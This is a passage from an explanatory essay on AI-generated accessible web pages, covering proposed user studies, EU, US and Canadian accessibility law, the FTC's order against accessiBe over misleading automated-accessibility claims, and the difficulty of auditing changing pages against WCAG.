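A site owner who has to build an accessible page and also maintain a generator pays for both, and cost was Nielsen's original complaint. The generator could instead run in the user's browser, as Ryskeldiev's does. One tool would then work on many sites, and Ruth wouldn't have to tell each shop that she is blind.

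### What would settle the argument

The two sides disagree about several things that researchers could measure.

| Disagreement | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Do shared standards fail, or do owners fail to apply them? | The same people try the current page, a properly repaired page and a generated page |
| Is a better fit worth the loss of a familiar layout? | People return for several weeks to a shared page, a personal page that stays the same, or one that changes at every visit |
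| Can a system learn people's needs safely? | Some people choose their settings and others get the system's guesses, and researchers count wrong changes and missing information |
| Do owners neglect the original? | Researchers count faults on original pages before and after owners add a generator, and on similar sites without one |

The comparison between a generated interface and a repaired page matters most, because outperforming an inaccessible page doesn't show that accessibility standards have failed. The repaired page and the generator should cost the same to build and run. Otherwise, the test would only show that the more expensive option was better.

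The second has to last for weeks because a single session favours generated pages. Suppose a shared page takes Tom ten minutes the first time and two minutes on each later visit, while a page generated anew each time always takes him four. After four visits he has spent 16 minutes with either one, and from then on the shared page takes less time overall. A personal page that stayed the same might be faster than both.

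For the last comparison, researchers would have to switch the generator off before counting faults. Website owners who buy a generator may already have cared less about accessibility, so it would be better for a web agency to offer it to randomly chosen clients first.

### What the law requires

The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive, has applied since 28 June 2025. It requires consumer services such as online shops, banking, e-books and passenger transport websites to follow the same four principles as WCAG. It does not prescribe how a company builds its pages, so a generated interface can comply. The company also needs procedures to keep the service compliant when it changes. Service businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million are exempt. This exemption probably covers the hairdresser but not Tom's railway.

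In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act covers both public bodies and businesses, but its regulations set a technical standard only for public bodies' websites. A 2024 rule requires state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, including for content that contractors supply. Four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it from 24 April 2026 to 26 April 2027. Governments serving fewer than 50,000 people, and special districts, now have until 26 April 2028. Work on a similar rule for private businesses is on hold indefinitely, according to Palamountain (2026).

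One of the Department of Justice's reasons for the delay was that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". It also noted that public bodies had been using AI to produce large amounts of potentially inaccessible content. Staffing and budgets were also reasons, but the delay looks much like what May had warned about, that disabled people would wait while technology improves. The department estimated that the delay would save $2.775 billion over ten years, and said it could not quantify the effect on the rule's benefits. It may also propose changes to the rule's requirements.

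The 2024 rule allows Nielsen's idea only in limited cases. A public body may offer a separate accessible version only if technical or legal limits prevent it from making the main one accessible. It may use methods other than WCAG if they provide substantially equivalent or greater accessibility and usability. A city could try to defend a generated interface as such a method, but it would need evidence from users, which hardly anyone has collected.

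Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's disability to distort their behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A patronising weekend plan would not meet that threshold. The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to meet EU accessibility requirements by design. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

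A generated interface can be unusable for disabled people or treat them unfairly, and a Canadian standard addresses both problems. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published CAN-ASC-6.2, on accessible and equitable AI systems, in 2025. It calls for disabled people to take part throughout an AI system's development and use. Following the standard is voluntary unless a regulation makes it binding.

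### The order against accessiBe

Companies that promise automatic accessibility can also break consumer law. accessiBe sells accessWidget, a plug-in that alters a website's appearance and code while someone is visiting. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says in its *Complaint* that the company promised one line of code would satisfy 30% of WCAG's requirements at once and AI would take care of the other 70% within 48 hours. The company also promised that the software would then rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. The standard plan cost $490 a year.

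According to the FTC, accessiBe's plug-in failed to fix basic parts of some sites, such as menus, headings, tables and images. In its complaint, quoted in Silktide's *FTC proposes $1 million fine against accessiBe over misleading AI accessibility claims*, the FTC also says that accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly every site they checked by hand. accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

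The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 April 2025 requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. It also bars the company from claiming, without reliable evidence, that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG or keep it compliant as the content changes. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods accepted in their profession.

The order binds only accessiBe and does not ban automated repair, but the FTC could bring a similar case against another company that made such claims for a page generator. The case concerned a product already on sale, and in its letters to people who had commented, the FTC acknowledged that a well-meaning owner who relies on an ineffective product may delay adopting a more effective one. Critics of generated interfaces worry mainly about this same delay.

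### Can a changing page conform?

WCAG conformance applies to whole pages, and if a task takes several pages, all of them must conform. An auditor can check a fixed booking process and record the date of the check. But if the system generates new pages for the next customer, that audit provides little evidence that those pages conform.

Full individualisation also conflicts with the standard in principle, because a page has to meet the same criteria whoever uses it. If a system gives a sighted mouse user a page that doesn't work from the keyboard, the page fails, even though that user may never notice. An audio-only page could suit Ruth and still fail because it has no text for a deaf visitor.

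WCAG makes some allowance for content that an owner cannot control, such as visitors' comments. The owner can still claim conformance by monitoring the page and correcting faults within two business days. This allowance probably does not cover text from a model that the owner chose and instructed. A generated page may also exist for only a few minutes, so there would be nothing left to correct.

An owner could test a random sample of generated pages instead. If $n$ pages contain no faults, then with 95% confidence the share of faulty pages is below

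$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that fewer than 1% of pages are faulty, the owner would need 299 pages in a row without a fault. People would have to examine them, because automated checkers miss many problems. Coding agents have not come close to this, as the 90 faulty websites in Huq and colleagues' study show.

The system can serve a group badly even when a sample of its pages shows no faults. If one customer in 100 uses a switch, the 299 pages will include about three made for switch users. Three good pages are compatible with a fault rate of up to 63% for that group. The owner would have to take a separate sample for each kind of need, and new samples whenever the model changed.

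Complaints are also hard to investigate. If Ana reports that she could not choose a concert with the keyboard, the company's staff may open the page and see a different version that works. They could save a copy of every page, but because each page is adapted to a customer, the copies would also be a record of customers' disabilities, which the company would have to protect.

The accessible base could avoid much of this. Under WCAG, a page that fails still counts as conforming if people can reach a version that passes from it by an accessible route. That version must have the same language, information and functions, and be equally up to date. The railway could then audit one fixed page thoroughly and link to it from every generated one. Under the 2024 rule, however, a US public body could seldom rely on such a link. If the railway added a refund option only to the generated versions, it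 could no longer rely on the fixed page for conformance.
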